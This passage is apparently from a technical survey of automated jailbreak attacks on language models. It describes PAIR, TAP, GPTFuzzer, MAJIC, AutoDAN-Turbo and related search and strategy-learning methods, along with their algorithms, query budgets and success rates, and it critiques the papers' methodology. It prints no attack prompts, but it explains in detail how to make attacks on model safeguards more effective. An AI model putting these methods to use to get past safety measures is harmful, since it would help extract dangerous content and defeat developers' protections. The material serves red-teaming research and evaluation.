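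In the original tests, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 JailbreakBench requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% against Llama 2, 3% against Claude Instant 1.2 and none against Claude 2.1. Chao and colleagues judged the replies with Llama Guard, a safety classifier they chose because it rarely counted a failed attempt as a success. In their check it missed 47% of real successes, so some of these rates may be too low. All the targets date from 2024 or earlier.

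PAIR still works on some newer models. In *TrailBlazer*, Yoon, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested it on 156 AdvBench requests, with 50 queries per request. GPT-4o judged the responses, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as success. PAIR succeeded on 84% of requests against Gemma 3 12B, 76% against Llama 3.2 11B, 52% against Qwen3 14B and 47% against gpt-oss-20B. This version may differ from the original, because the paper lists PAIR among the methods trained separately for each target, and PAIR as published has no trained part.

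### TAP: branching and pruning

PAIR gives every stream the same number of rounds, whether or not its prompts are getting anywhere. Mehrotra and colleagues designed TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, to move the effort toward the prompts that score best. It arranges its attempts in a tree with the goal at the root. Three numbers control the tree's size: the branching factor $b$ is how many revisions the attacker model writes of each prompt, the width $w$ is how many prompts the program keeps at each level, and the depth $d$ is the maximum number of levels. At each level, the program does the following:

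1. **Branch.** For every prompt kept from the previous level, the attacker model writes $b$ revisions. It sees the history of that branch but not of the others.
2. **Prune off-topic prompts.** An evaluator model checks whether each revision still asks for the same information as the goal, and the program deletes those that don't.
3. **Query and score.** The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
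4. **Prune by score.** If more than $w$ prompts remain, the program keeps the $w$ with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

Setting $b = 1$ and switching off both kinds of pruning turns TAP into a single PAIR stream. Each prompt then has one revision, so the tree becomes a chain, and the branch's history is the whole conversation so far. PAIR's 30 streams correspond to 30 chains that share no information.

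### How large the tree gets

A quick upper bound on the number of attempts is $d \times w \times b$. For $d = 5$, $w = 4$ and $b = 4$, this gives 80, which is also the number of attempts per goal that Zhang and colleagues allow in their experiments. A tree that starts from a single root cannot reach this bound. The first level has only the root to revise, so it contains 4 attempts instead of 16. Each of the other four levels revises 4 prompts in 4 ways, and the total is

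$$4 + 4\times 16 = 68.$$

Pruning off-topic prompts reduces the number of queries, and it can reduce the number of attempts as well. Suppose, as an invented example, that the evaluator rejects exactly a quarter of the prompts at every level:

| Level | Attempts if nothing is off topic | Attempts if a quarter are off topic | Queries if a quarter are off topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
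| 2 | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| **Total** | **68** | **64** | **48** |

Only three prompts survive the first level, so the second has 12 attempts instead of 16. Every later level has at least four surviving prompts to revise. The budget of the same search could therefore be given as 80, 64 or 48, and a paper that reports only one of these numbers should specify which it is.

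Mehrotra and colleagues used larger settings in their experiments, with $d = 10$, $w = 10$ and $b = 4$. The quick bound is 400 attempts, and the same count from a single root gives $4 + 16 + 8\times 40 = 340$. The average numbers of attempts were far lower because most searches ended early.

### What branching and pruning contribute

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 AdvBench requests, using Vicuna 13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge for both. Some of the results were:

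| Target | PAIR | Mean queries | TAP | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

Newer models have replaced all six, so these rates are out of date, but the comparison between the methods is still informative. TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on the four OpenAI models and used fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP used more than twice as many queries as PAIR, so some of its advantage there may come from the extra tries.

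To find out which part of TAP mattered, Mehrotra and colleagues removed one part at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, too large a drop to be chance with 50 goals. They ran this variant 40 times per goal and counted a goal as achieved if any run succeeded, so the drop isn't simply due to having a single chain. The variant's success rate is close to PAIR's 44%, which also comes from many separate chains.

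Without off-topic pruning, the success rate fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that success fell despite the extra queries because off-topic prompts left in the tree compete for the ten places at each level and can push out all the on-topic ones. Pruning clearly saves queries, but the 12-point drop in success is only six goals out of 50, so it could be due to chance.

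The TAP paper doesn't test the method without pruning by score, so the experiment supports branching and off-topic pruning, on one target, but not the rule for deciding which branches to continue.

### Sharing more within a goal

TAP doesn't share results between branches, so queries in one branch may repeat a framing that always led to refusals in another. *Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) introduces GoAT, which gives the attacker model recent attempts from neighboring branches when it writes a new prompt. GoAT also filters more strictly before querying, scoring each candidate for relevance and sending only the top ten to the target. It is separate from GAP (Graph of Attacks with Pruning), another extension of TAP from the same year.

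Against Llama 2 7B, GoAT succeeded on 20% of goals, compared with 4% for TAP. When Akbar-Tajari and colleagues replaced the attacker model Vicuna with Mixtral, GoAT's rate rose to 62%, so changing the attacker model made a bigger difference than changing the search method. GoAT also differs from TAP in its filter and in the examples it gives the attacker model, so the 16-point gain over TAP can't be credited to sharing alone.

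The other comparisons are less convincing. Against GPT-4, GoAT scored 94% to TAP's 90% but averaged more queries, 34.3 to 28.8. For Claude 3, the paper reports 68% in one place and 12% in another, apparently with the same attacker model, and doesn't explain the difference.

*TrailBlazer* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The program chooses whether to rephrase the prompt template, shorten it, expand it, write a similar one or combine it with another, and GPT-3.5 Turbo carries out the edit. The reward is the similarity between the target's reply and a reference answer from a model without safety training.

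Yoon and colleagues built on an earlier method, RLbreaker, which chose each edit based only on the current prompt. They added a window of the last four or five steps that records each step's prompt, edit, reward and a few features of the reply, such as whether it was a refusal. An attention component learns which of those steps to weight most. Against Llama 3.2 11B, the success rate rose from 37% without the window to 65% with one past step and 96% with five. The average number of queries per success fell from 21.4 to 6.3. Against gpt-oss-20B, the success rate rose from 4% to 85%.

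Recent history within a goal therefore seems very useful to a method that previously had none. PAIR already gives its attacker model the history of each stream, which may partly explain why it did so much better than RLbreaker on gpt-oss-20B (47% against 4%). Yoon and colleagues chose a five-step window for Llama because it gave the best result (96%, against 90% for a four-step window). They apparently compared the windows on the same 156 goals that they report, so the 96% is probably somewhat too high.

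TrailBlazer also isn't purely a per-goal search. Before the evaluation, it trains a policy on 364 other AdvBench requests. The window of past steps that the policy reads starts empty for each goal, but the policy's weights carry over what it has learned. The limit of 50 queries per goal doesn't include the queries used in training.

That learning carried over well to some new settings and badly to others. Without further training, TrailBlazer had a success rate of at least 91% on HarmBench against three of its four targets, but its rate against gpt-oss-20B dropped from 85% to 54%. A policy trained against Llama 3.2 11B succeeded on 95% of goals against Qwen3 14B but only 1% against gpt-oss-20B.

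### Where per-goal search goes wrong

When TAP prunes by score, it greedily keeps the $w$ prompts that score highest at that step. Suppose $w = 2$ and four prompts score 4, 3, 1 and 1. TAP keeps the first two, so if a revision of one of the others would have scored 10, the search never reaches it. This follows from the algorithm, but Mehrotra and colleagues didn't measure how often it happens.

When the target refuses everything, every prompt scores 1 and TAP breaks ties arbitrarily, so pruning by score becomes a random choice. Randomness in the target's replies causes further errors. A prompt that works 40% of the time has a 60% chance of failing its only trial, and the program may then delete it. Mehrotra and colleagues avoided most of this randomness by setting the target's temperature to 0 where they could, but an attacker can't always do that with a deployed model.

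The attacker model also tends to repeat itself. When Chao and colleagues ran streams for more than 50 rounds, PAIR's success rate fell because the attacker model kept producing much the same prompt. Yoon and colleagues describe a similar pattern on gpt-oss-20B, where methods without a history were refused repeatedly and could not recover. Short streams and branching limit this repetition by starting again from somewhere else, but they don't prevent the new start from leading back to the same ideas.

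Starting afresh on each goal can also waste queries. In PAIR's tests against Vicuna, the role-playing instructions found 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks when Chao and colleagues ran them alone. A program that recorded its results could have detected this after a few goals and used those instructions more. PAIR instead spreads its streams over all three sets of instructions on every goal.

Some knowledge about which goals are hard could also carry over from one model to another. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many tries Best-of-N needed, and for most pairs of models the rankings had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. A program could therefore use results from one model to divide its budget on the next, whereas per-goal search gives every request the same limit regardless of difficulty.

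Hughes and colleagues also tested reusing earlier successes. In front of each new HarmBench request, they placed examples of harmful replies they had already obtained to a set of AdvBench requests. This prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with Best-of-N, it cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

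## Reusing prompts and choosing from a fixed set of strategies

The prefix of earlier successes that Hughes and colleagues tried is a simple way to carry experience from one goal to the next. A program can also keep the prompts that worked and build new ones from them, or start from a prepared list of strategies and learn which to try. It then carries over a list of prompts or strategies ($M$ in the earlier notation), with some record of how well each has done.

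### GPTFuzzer: a growing pool of templates

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, borrowed a method from software testing. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and keeps the ones that trigger something new as starting points for further alterations. GPTFuzzer does this with jailbreak templates, which are prompts with a placeholder where any request can go:

1. **Fill the pool.** The program starts with 77 templates that people had written and shared online.
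2. **Select.** It picks a template from the pool.
3. **Mutate.** A language model (GPT-3.5 in the experiments) writes a variation in the same style, merges the template with another one, adds text at the start, shortens it or rephrases it.
4. **Test.** The program inserts a goal into the new template and sends the prompt to the target, and a trained classifier judges the reply.
5. **Return.** A template that worked joins the pool, and the program discards the others.

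*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same evolutionary idea, but its genetic algorithm ranks prompts by how likely the target is to begin its reply with a compliant phrase. This requires token probabilities, so the method isn't strictly black-box.

GPTFuzzer can run as a per-goal search, attacking one goal at a time and restarting from the original templates for each. Results on one goal influence the search for others only when the program tests each new template on many goals at once. In an experiment against Llama 2 7B, it tried every new template on all 100 goals and used the share of successes as the template's reward, so the budget of 50,000 queries covered about 500 templates.

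The best human-written template worked on 20% of the goals, and the best five together worked on 47%. After the search, the best new template worked on 60%, and the best five together worked on 87%. The figures for the new templates are somewhat inflated because the search chose its best templates on the same 100 goals.

In a second, fairer test, Yu and colleagues developed templates against three models, then tried the best five on 100 new requests and on models the search had never queried. At least one of the five worked on over 90% of the requests against Claude 2 and on over 60% against GPT-4. Those models date from 2023, but the result shows that a template can be useful well beyond the goals and models used to develop it.

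The peer-reviewed version, *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), started with a harder set of 100 requests, on which all 77 human-written templates had failed. Against Llama 2 7B, the best new template worked on 57.8% of them and the best five on 85.0%, averaged over five runs.

A template needs only one success in 100 replies to join the pool, and in validation the classifier wrongly counted 2.7% of failures as successes. If its errors were independent, a useless template would have a $1-0.973^{100}\approx 94\%$ chance of getting in. The true figure is probably lower, since errors cluster and plain refusals are easy to judge. The pool can still fill up with templates admitted because of classifier errors, so how the program selects from it matters a great deal.

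### How early winners crowd out the rest

The simplest selection rules are to pick templates at random or in rotation, but these spend as many queries on bad templates as on good ones. A rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) uses the record instead. It picks the template with the highest value of

$$\bar r + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the template's average reward, $n$ is how often the program has selected it, $N$ is the total number of selections and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors templates that have done well, and the second favors those with few trials. Suppose $c = 1$ and the pool holds two templates. One has averaged 0.6 over 20 selections, which gives $0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14$. The other earned nothing on its only selection, which gives $0 + 1.74 = 1.74$, so the program tries it again.

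Despite this allowance for untested templates, Yu and colleagues found that UCB concentrated on a few seeds and their descendants. They arranged the templates in a tree, with each mutant below its parent, and adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which walks down from the root by choosing the child with the highest UCB-type score. Their version, MCTS-Explore, has a 10% chance at each step of stopping early and mutating the current template, so that older templates can be selected again. It also subtracts 0.1 from a successful template's reward for every node on its path, which discourages long lines of descent, but never lets the reward fall below 0.2.

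These settings discard a lot of information. On a path of four nodes, including the root, a template that works on 60% of goals gets $0.6-0.4=0.2$, and one that works on 1% also gets 0.2 because that is the minimum.

The experiments on Llama 2 7B show how much selection matters:

| Selection rule | Best template | Best five together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| Random | 34.3% | 55.5% |
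| Ordinary tree search | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| UCB | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| MCTS-Explore | 57.8% | 85.0% |

Using the record at all raised the best template's success rate by at least 16 percentage points. Protecting templates from being crowded out added only 4 points over UCB, and the full method's success rate had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. Early winners crowded out other templates in these experiments, but this seems to have lowered the success rate only modestly. The loss could be larger in a longer search, or if the target's developer blocked the favored family of templates.

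### GAP: letting branches read each other's successes

GPTFuzzer stores templates and their rewards but doesn't show the mutating model why the templates worked. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (GAP; Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) instead stores whole paths, meaning the sequence of prompts, replies and scores that led to a result. GAP keeps TAP's pruning of off-topic and low-scoring prompts but changes what the attacker model can read.

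TAP keeps each branch's history separate, while GAP collects the paths from all branches, sorts them by their highest score and puts the best ones (ten in the experiments) into a shared context used for every later expansion. Suppose one branch has reached a score of 7 while another has received only 1s. To revise the second branch, TAP gives the attacker model only that branch's failed attempts, while GAP also includes the path that reached 7.

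Schwartz and colleagues write that this context also carries over between goals, so later searches need smaller trees. However, their published algorithm starts each goal with an empty history and builds the context only from that goal's paths. Implemented as written, the algorithm is a per-goal search with better information sharing between branches, much like GoAT.

With the same attacker model, GAP averaged a 94.7% success rate and TAP 82.7%, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of sharing paths within a goal from that of sharing them across goals. Reusing a path for a new goal is also difficult because its prompts were about an earlier request, and the attacker model has to work out which of their features were useful in general and which only suited that request.

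GPTFuzzer avoids this difficulty by accepting only templates that any request fits into. Yu and colleagues excluded human-written templates that needed rewriting for each goal, even though some may be effective. They acknowledge that a keyword filter could still catch the request, because it stays unchanged inside the template.

### Learning which item on a list to try

A prepared list of strategies is less tied to particular goals, because the attacker model writes a new prompt for each request. PAP (2024) rewrites requests using a taxonomy of persuasion techniques from social science. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) combines a list of attack styles with a list of risk categories and keeps the best prompt it finds for each combination. It compares prompts only within the same combination, so one successful style can't displace all the others.

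With a fixed list of jailbreaks, the main thing left to learn is which one to try first. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For each of 9,036 training requests, the program picks one of 70 known jailbreaks, checks whether it worked and uses the result to adjust later choices. Testing every jailbreak on every request would take more than 630,000 queries.

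The program then applied what it had learned to 1,239 new requests. The best-performing bandit rule was Thompson sampling, which picks each item on the list in proportion to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. Across 15 open-weight models, it succeeded about 37 percentage points more often than picking at random.

Much of this gain probably comes from choosing jailbreaks to suit the target model. One jailbreak had an average success rate of 73% across all models, among the highest, but worked on only 6% of requests against gpt-oss-20B, where Thompson sampling reached 49%. The subject of the requests mattered much less. When Shukla and colleagues trained on five subject areas and tested on a sixth, average success rates changed by at most about 6 points.

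The models answered an average of 44% of the requests with no jailbreak, so these success rates call for caution. In another experiment, Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 best jailbreaks and left the ten worst. Several selection rules still succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. But 50% is only slightly better than sending the requests unaltered, so the rules had mostly learned which jailbreaks reduced success the least.

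### The ceiling on a fixed list

If the target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, a fixed list of prompts can achieve only the goals for which at least one prompt works, regardless of the order in which the program tries them. Yu and colleagues measured this limit for their 77 human-written templates by trying each one on 100 goals against Llama 2 7B, with randomness switched off. At least one template worked on 54 goals. The best five covered 47, so perfect selection from all 77 could have added only seven more.

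Mutating the templates removed this limit. GPTFuzzer attacked the remaining 46 goals one at a time, with up to 500 queries each, and achieved 43 of them with an average of 178 queries. When it started from only the five best templates, it achieved all 46 with an average of 22 queries, not counting the 7,700 queries it had taken to identify those templates.

A list of strategies is less limiting than a list of finished prompts, because an attacker model can apply one strategy in many ways and combine it with others. But the program still can't find an approach that neither the list nor the attacker model's own variations contain. Even GPTFuzzer, which writes new templates, tends to reuse the expressions and structures of its seeds, and Yu and colleagues list this lack of novelty as a limitation.

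### MAJIC: learning what to try after a failure

*MAJIC* (Qi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) learns which strategy to try after a particular one has failed, whereas a bandit learns which item works best overall. Its pool contains five kinds of disguise for a request, three adapted from earlier attacks and two new. After each failure, the attacker model rewrites the prompt with another strategy from the pool, so the disguises can build on one another.

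The method chooses the next strategy using a Markov transition matrix, where the entry $M_{ij}$ is the probability of trying strategy $j$ when strategy $i$ has just failed. The method is Markovian because this choice depends only on the last strategy.

MAJIC fills in the matrix before it contacts the target, using 50 requests and a stand-in model, Llama 3 8B. It applies every strategy to every request, then follows each failure with each possible second strategy. If strategy A failed on 40 requests and strategy B then worked on 10 of them, the score for A followed by B is 0.25. A softmax function turns each row of scores into probabilities, and its temperature controls how strongly it favors higher scores. With five strategies, this preparation takes up to 1,500 calls to the stand-in model, which don't count as queries to the target.

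During the attack, MAJIC updates the entry it has just used:

$$M_{ij}^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,M_{ij} + \alpha\,(r + \gamma\, m_j).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the outcome, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. The term $m_j$ is the largest entry in the row for strategy $j$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Qi and colleagues took this form from Q-learning, a method for learning the long-run value of actions.

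Here is one update with three strategies and invented numbers:

| | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **After A fails** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| **After B fails** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **After C fails** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Strategy A has just failed, and the program draws B from the first row. The largest entry in B's row is 0.60. If B works, the entry for A followed by B becomes

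$$0.9\times 0.50 + 0.1\,(1 + 0.5\times 0.60) = 0.58.$$

If B fails, it becomes

$$0.9\times 0.50 + 0.1\,(0 + 0.5\times 0.60) = 0.48.$$

The first row adds up to 1.08 or 0.98. The published formula doesn't correct this, so a program has to rescale the row before drawing from it again. After a success, rescaling gives about 0.19, 0.54 and 0.28.

The entry drops only a little after the failure because the rule also gives B some credit for leading to C, which looks promising after B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this credit would outweigh the failure, and the entry would rise slightly to 0.504.

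To keep strategies that succeed early from dominating, MAJIC also periodically mixes the matrix with a uniform one. It replaces each entry $M_{ij}$ with $(1-\beta)M_{ij} + \beta/K$, where $K$ is the number of strategies and $\beta$ sets the strength of the reset. With $\beta = 0.1$ and three strategies, an entry of 0.90 falls to about 0.84, and an entry of 0.02 rises to about 0.05.

### What MAJIC's results show about learning

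In the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Qi and colleagues claim that MAJIC has a success rate of over 90% with fewer than 15 queries on average, on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On HarmBench's 400 requests, it succeeded on 95.7% against GPT-4o with an average of 13.1 queries, and on 98.5% against Gemini with 6.3. Its success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41.2%. All three models date from 2024, so these results provide little evidence of how well MAJIC works on current models.

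Qi and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to determine which attacks succeeded. They also scored the replies for harmfulness, following StrongREJECT, and the average for GPT-4o was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the successes were therefore probably vague or incomplete answers.

The tests with parts of MAJIC removed are more useful for understanding what learning contributes. All of these are on GPT-4o:

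| Starting matrix | Updates during the attack | ASR | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random choice) | no | 65.2% | 33.4 |
| Uniform | yes | 70.3% | 26.5 |
| Learned on the stand-in model | no | 76.5% | 20.2 |
| Learned on the stand-in model | yes | 95.7% | 13.1 |

Random choice from the pool succeeded on 65.2%, so much of the success comes from the strategies themselves. Learning from scratch on the target added only 5 points, which could be chance. Shukla and colleagues also found that most of their bandit rules did much worse without a training phase. Learning which of many items works takes more trials than an attack meant to use few queries can run.

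Updates helped far more when the matrix was already good, adding 19 points. This is hard to explain if MAJIC restores the original matrix for each goal. Each update changes one entry, which affects the search only if the same strategy fails again later, and that can happen only a few times in a search of 13 queries. The gain makes more sense if the updated matrix carries over from goal to goal, although this is unclear from the paper's description of the attack.

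### How long stored prompts last

A program's record of past successes can go out of date when the target model changes. Yu and colleagues give an example of a template that worked on one version of GPT-3.5 and failed on the next. In 2023, their best human-written template worked on 99 of 100 requests against ChatGPT. For the 2024 paper, they collected 100 requests on which all 77 templates failed against a newer GPT-3.5. They chose these requests because the templates failed on them, so the result doesn't measure the decline, but such requests must have been rare a year earlier.

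Developers can also update a separate filter much faster than the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested a jailbreak detector on human-written, reusable prompts from ten months of 2023. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. This makes stored templates less useful to attackers, because reusable prompts change slowly enough for the detector to keep up. However, the test assumed that attackers did not try to evade the detector, and a program that keeps mutating its templates might do better.

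Mutation can also revive templates that have stopped working. In a 2023 experiment, GPTFuzzer started with only the 47 templates that had failed on every goal against Llama 2 7B. Its five best new templates together worked on 93% of the goals, so a known template can still be a useful starting point for new ones after its exact text is blocked. This search had a budget of 50,000 queries, though, far more than reusing a working prompt requires.

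The pace of patching also affects what a benchmark result means. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches vulnerabilities every 24 hours. A real attacker who finds a universal jailbreak might get only a few answers before the patch, because they spend the rest of their time on other work. A test team could run a whole prepared list of requests through the same jailbreak on the first day. A high success rate from one stored prompt therefore shows how many requests the prompt works on, but not how many harmful answers an attacker could get before the developer patches it.

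## Learning a library of strategies from earlier attacks

MAJIC can only choose among five disguises that its developers prepared. A program can also write its own strategies by having a language model compare a prompt that scored well with one that scored badly and name the difference. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this over thousands of attempts and keeps the results in a library. Despite its name, it works differently from AutoDAN and needs only the target's text replies. Zhang and colleagues still used it as a baseline in 2026.

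### From attack log to strategy

AutoDAN-Turbo starts with an empty library and fills it during a warm-up:

1. **Attack without advice.** The attacker model makes up to 150 attempts on each of 50 requests, using any approach it can think of. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 in half-point steps, and a score above 8.5 ends the search.
2. **Keep a log.** For every attempt, the program records the prompt, the reply and the score.
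3. **Compare two records.** The program draws two records for the same goal at random. If the second scored higher, it passes both to another language model, the summarizer.
4. **Name the difference.** The summarizer writes a name and a one-sentence definition for whatever made the second prompt work better. It also sees the strategies already in the library and should reuse one of those if it fits.
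5. **Store the strategy.** The program saves the name, the definition, the better prompt as an example, and the gain in score.

Liu and colleagues define a strategy as any text information that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt. For two records of prompt, reply and score, $(P_i, R_i, S_i)$ and $(P_j, R_j, S_j)$, with $S_j > S_i$, the gain is $S_j - S_i$. The program files the entry under an embedding of $R_i$, the reply to the lower-scoring prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so similar texts have similar embeddings. The program uses $R_i$ because the strategy that helped after that reply may help again if the target later gives a similar one.

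After the warm-up, the program makes five passes over HarmBench's 400 requests. It now uses the library while it attacks, compares each attempt with the one before, and adds any new strategies. For the final test, it freezes the library and attacks the same 400 requests once more.

The summarizer's instructions include a list of 40 known persuasion techniques that it can use as strategy names, so Liu and colleagues' description of this process as discovering strategies from scratch, without human intervention, is only partly true. The attacker model doesn't receive the list during the warm-up, but it does receive the names once they are in the library.

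### Choosing a strategy for the next attempt

The first attempt on a goal uses no strategy because the target has not replied yet. After that, the program embeds the target's latest reply and finds the $2k$ entries whose stored replies are most similar to it. Of these, it keeps the $k$ entries with the largest gains.

Suppose the library has four entries:

| Entry | Similarity to the current reply | Past gain |
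| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 7 |

With $k = 1$, the program considers only the two most similar entries, 1 and 2, and picks entry 2 because its gain is larger. This excludes entry 4, which has the largest gain of all. With $k = 2$, all four entries qualify, and the program keeps entries 4 and 2. A larger $k$ therefore lets the program choose entries that have large gains but match less closely.

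The gains also determine the program's instructions to the attacker model. If the largest gain is above 5, the attacker model should use only that strategy, so with $k = 2$ it would get only entry 4, the worst match in the library. If the largest gain is between 2 and 5, the attacker model may combine all the strategies in that range. If every gain is below 2, the program lists the strategies as ones to avoid and requests a new strategy.

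Ranking strategies by gain favors those that started from a low score. A strategy that raised a reply's score from 1 to 7 (a gain of 6) ranks above one that raised it from 7 to 10 (a gain of 3), although only the second produced a success. Looking up entries by reply also gives little guidance when a target uses similar wording for all its refusals, as the gpt-oss models do.

### Did the strategy cause the higher score?

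The library depends on the assumption that the strategy named by the summarizer caused the second prompt's higher score. One comparison can't establish this, because the two prompts usually differ in many ways. In the warm-up, they are two random attempts at the same goal. Even in later passes, the attacker model doesn't revise the first prompt to produce the second, because the published instructions give it the goal and the retrieved strategies but not its own previous prompt. The summarizer names one of many possible explanations, and the procedure doesn't check whether it is correct.

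Chance can also produce a gain. Suppose every prompt has an 80% chance of scoring 1 and a 20% chance of scoring 6, whatever strategy it uses. If the program draws two records, the second is higher $0.8 \times 0.2 = 16\%$ of the time, and the program stores a useless strategy with a gain of 5. Now suppose the second prompt uses a strategy that really does double the chance of a 6, to 40%. The second record is then higher $0.8 \times 0.4 = 32\%$ of the time, and the stored gain is again 5. The two entries look identical. If one in ten of the differences that the summarizer might name is genuine in this sense, the share of genuine strategies in the library is

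$$\frac{0.1\times 0.32}{0.1\times 0.32+0.9\times 0.16}\approx 18\%.$$

Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so sending the same prompt twice should give nearly the same reply. But small changes to the prompt can still change the result, as they did with Best-of-N. AutoDAN-Turbo's judge sees the attacker's prompt as well as the reply, so a change in the prompt could also affect the score without making the reply more harmful.

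The published pseudocode is looser still, because it calls the summarizer whenever the second score is at least as high as the first, so two flat refusals could produce a strategy with a gain of 0. This probably does little harm, since the main text requires a strict improvement and the retrieval rules would present such an entry as something to avoid. The larger problem is that the pseudocode adds a strategy only if it isn't already in the library, so an entry stays the same whether its strategy works again or fails the next ten times.

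Liu and colleagues checked the summarizer against people. Five outside evaluators read 20 jailbreak prompts and chose the best description of each from four strategies and "other". Their agreement with Gemma 7B, the main summarizer, was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance agreement is one in five, this corresponds to agreement on 17 of the 20 prompts. The check shows that the summarizer can describe a prompt, but the evaluators didn't judge whether the strategy had caused the higher score.

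Another experiment suggests that the size of a single gain contains little information. Liu and colleagues had the judge rate each reply only as better than, worse than or about the same as the previous one, and the program picked at random among strategies that had brought an improvement. After 8,000 queries, this version's success rate was 34.4% against Llama 3 70B, compared with 38.8% for the normal version, and 33.9% against Gemma 7B, compared with 34.2%. With 400 goals, both differences could be due to chance.

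A direct test would apply each named strategy to new prompts, keep the rest of each prompt unchanged, and compare the results with those of rewrites that don't use the strategy. The test would need many more queries per strategy, but it could be done once, before the library goes into use.

### Results on HarmBench

With Llama 3 70B as the attacker model and summarizer, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of the HarmBench requests against GPT-4-1106-turbo, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. After Liu and colleagues added seven human-designed strategies, the rate rose to 93.4%. These results and the paper's other targets are now dated, and success varied greatly between models even at the time. With Gemma 7B as the attacker model, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 1.6% of requests against Claude 2.1, slightly less than sending the requests unaltered (2.0%).

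The paper's headline claim is a "74.3% higher" average success rate than the next-best method, Rainbow Teaming. This is a relative increase. The averages over eight targets were 57.7% and 33.1%, a difference of 24.6 percentage points, and $24.6/33.1 = 74.3\%$.

These success rates come from the HarmBench classifier, which was not used to guide the search. Liu and colleagues also graded the replies with StrongREJECT, and AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25 out of 1. If this average and the average success rate cover the same replies, the successful replies scored at most about $0.25/0.577 = 0.43$ on average, so many were probably vague or incomplete.

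Adding the seven strategies after the program had gone 3,000 attempts without finding anything new raised the rate against GPT-4-1106-turbo by 4.9 points, compared with 1.7 points when they were added at the start. Liu and colleagues suggest that late additions help more because a full library offers more strategies to combine them with. With Gemma 7B as the attacker model, the late addition raised the rate from 73.8% to 81.9%. However, the main results give Gemma's rate without any added strategies as 83.8%, so one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run.

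With the finished library, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries per success, while TAP needed 51.7 and PAIR 52.6. These averages exclude the queries used to build the library. The paper reports learning runs of up to 50,000 queries, or 125 per goal. Since the library saves 45 queries per success compared with TAP, it would take about 1,100 successful attacks to offset 50,000 learning queries. Building a library makes sense for someone who plans to attack many goals, or who can build it on a cheap local model and use it elsewhere.

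Liu and colleagues gave the older methods the same total number of attempts, which is fairer than ignoring the learning stage. With 10 queries per goal, AutoDAN-Turbo was only slightly ahead, succeeding on 6% to 20% of requests depending on the target, compared with 2% to 16% for TAP. Its success rate kept rising with more queries, while those of PAIR and TAP stayed the same from 25 to 125 queries per goal.

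These flat curves may not come from longer runs. TAP's final rate against Gemini Pro is 38.8%, the same figure as in the paper's separate comparison with the attacks in HarmBench, but the main results give 57.4% for the same attack and target. If 57.4% is right, AutoDAN-Turbo's rate of 66.3% on Gemini Pro, with Gemma 7B as the attacker model, is about 9 points higher than TAP's rather than 28.

### How much the library transfers

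The final test used the same 400 requests as the five learning passes, and each library entry contains a full example prompt. The program could therefore retrieve a prompt that had already worked on the request it was attacking. To test for this, Liu and colleagues used libraries built on HarmBench to attack requests from four other collections, including AdvBench. Success rates fell by less than 4 percentage points, so most of the success doesn't seem to depend on having seen the same requests. But the other collections may contain easier requests, which would hide some of the loss.

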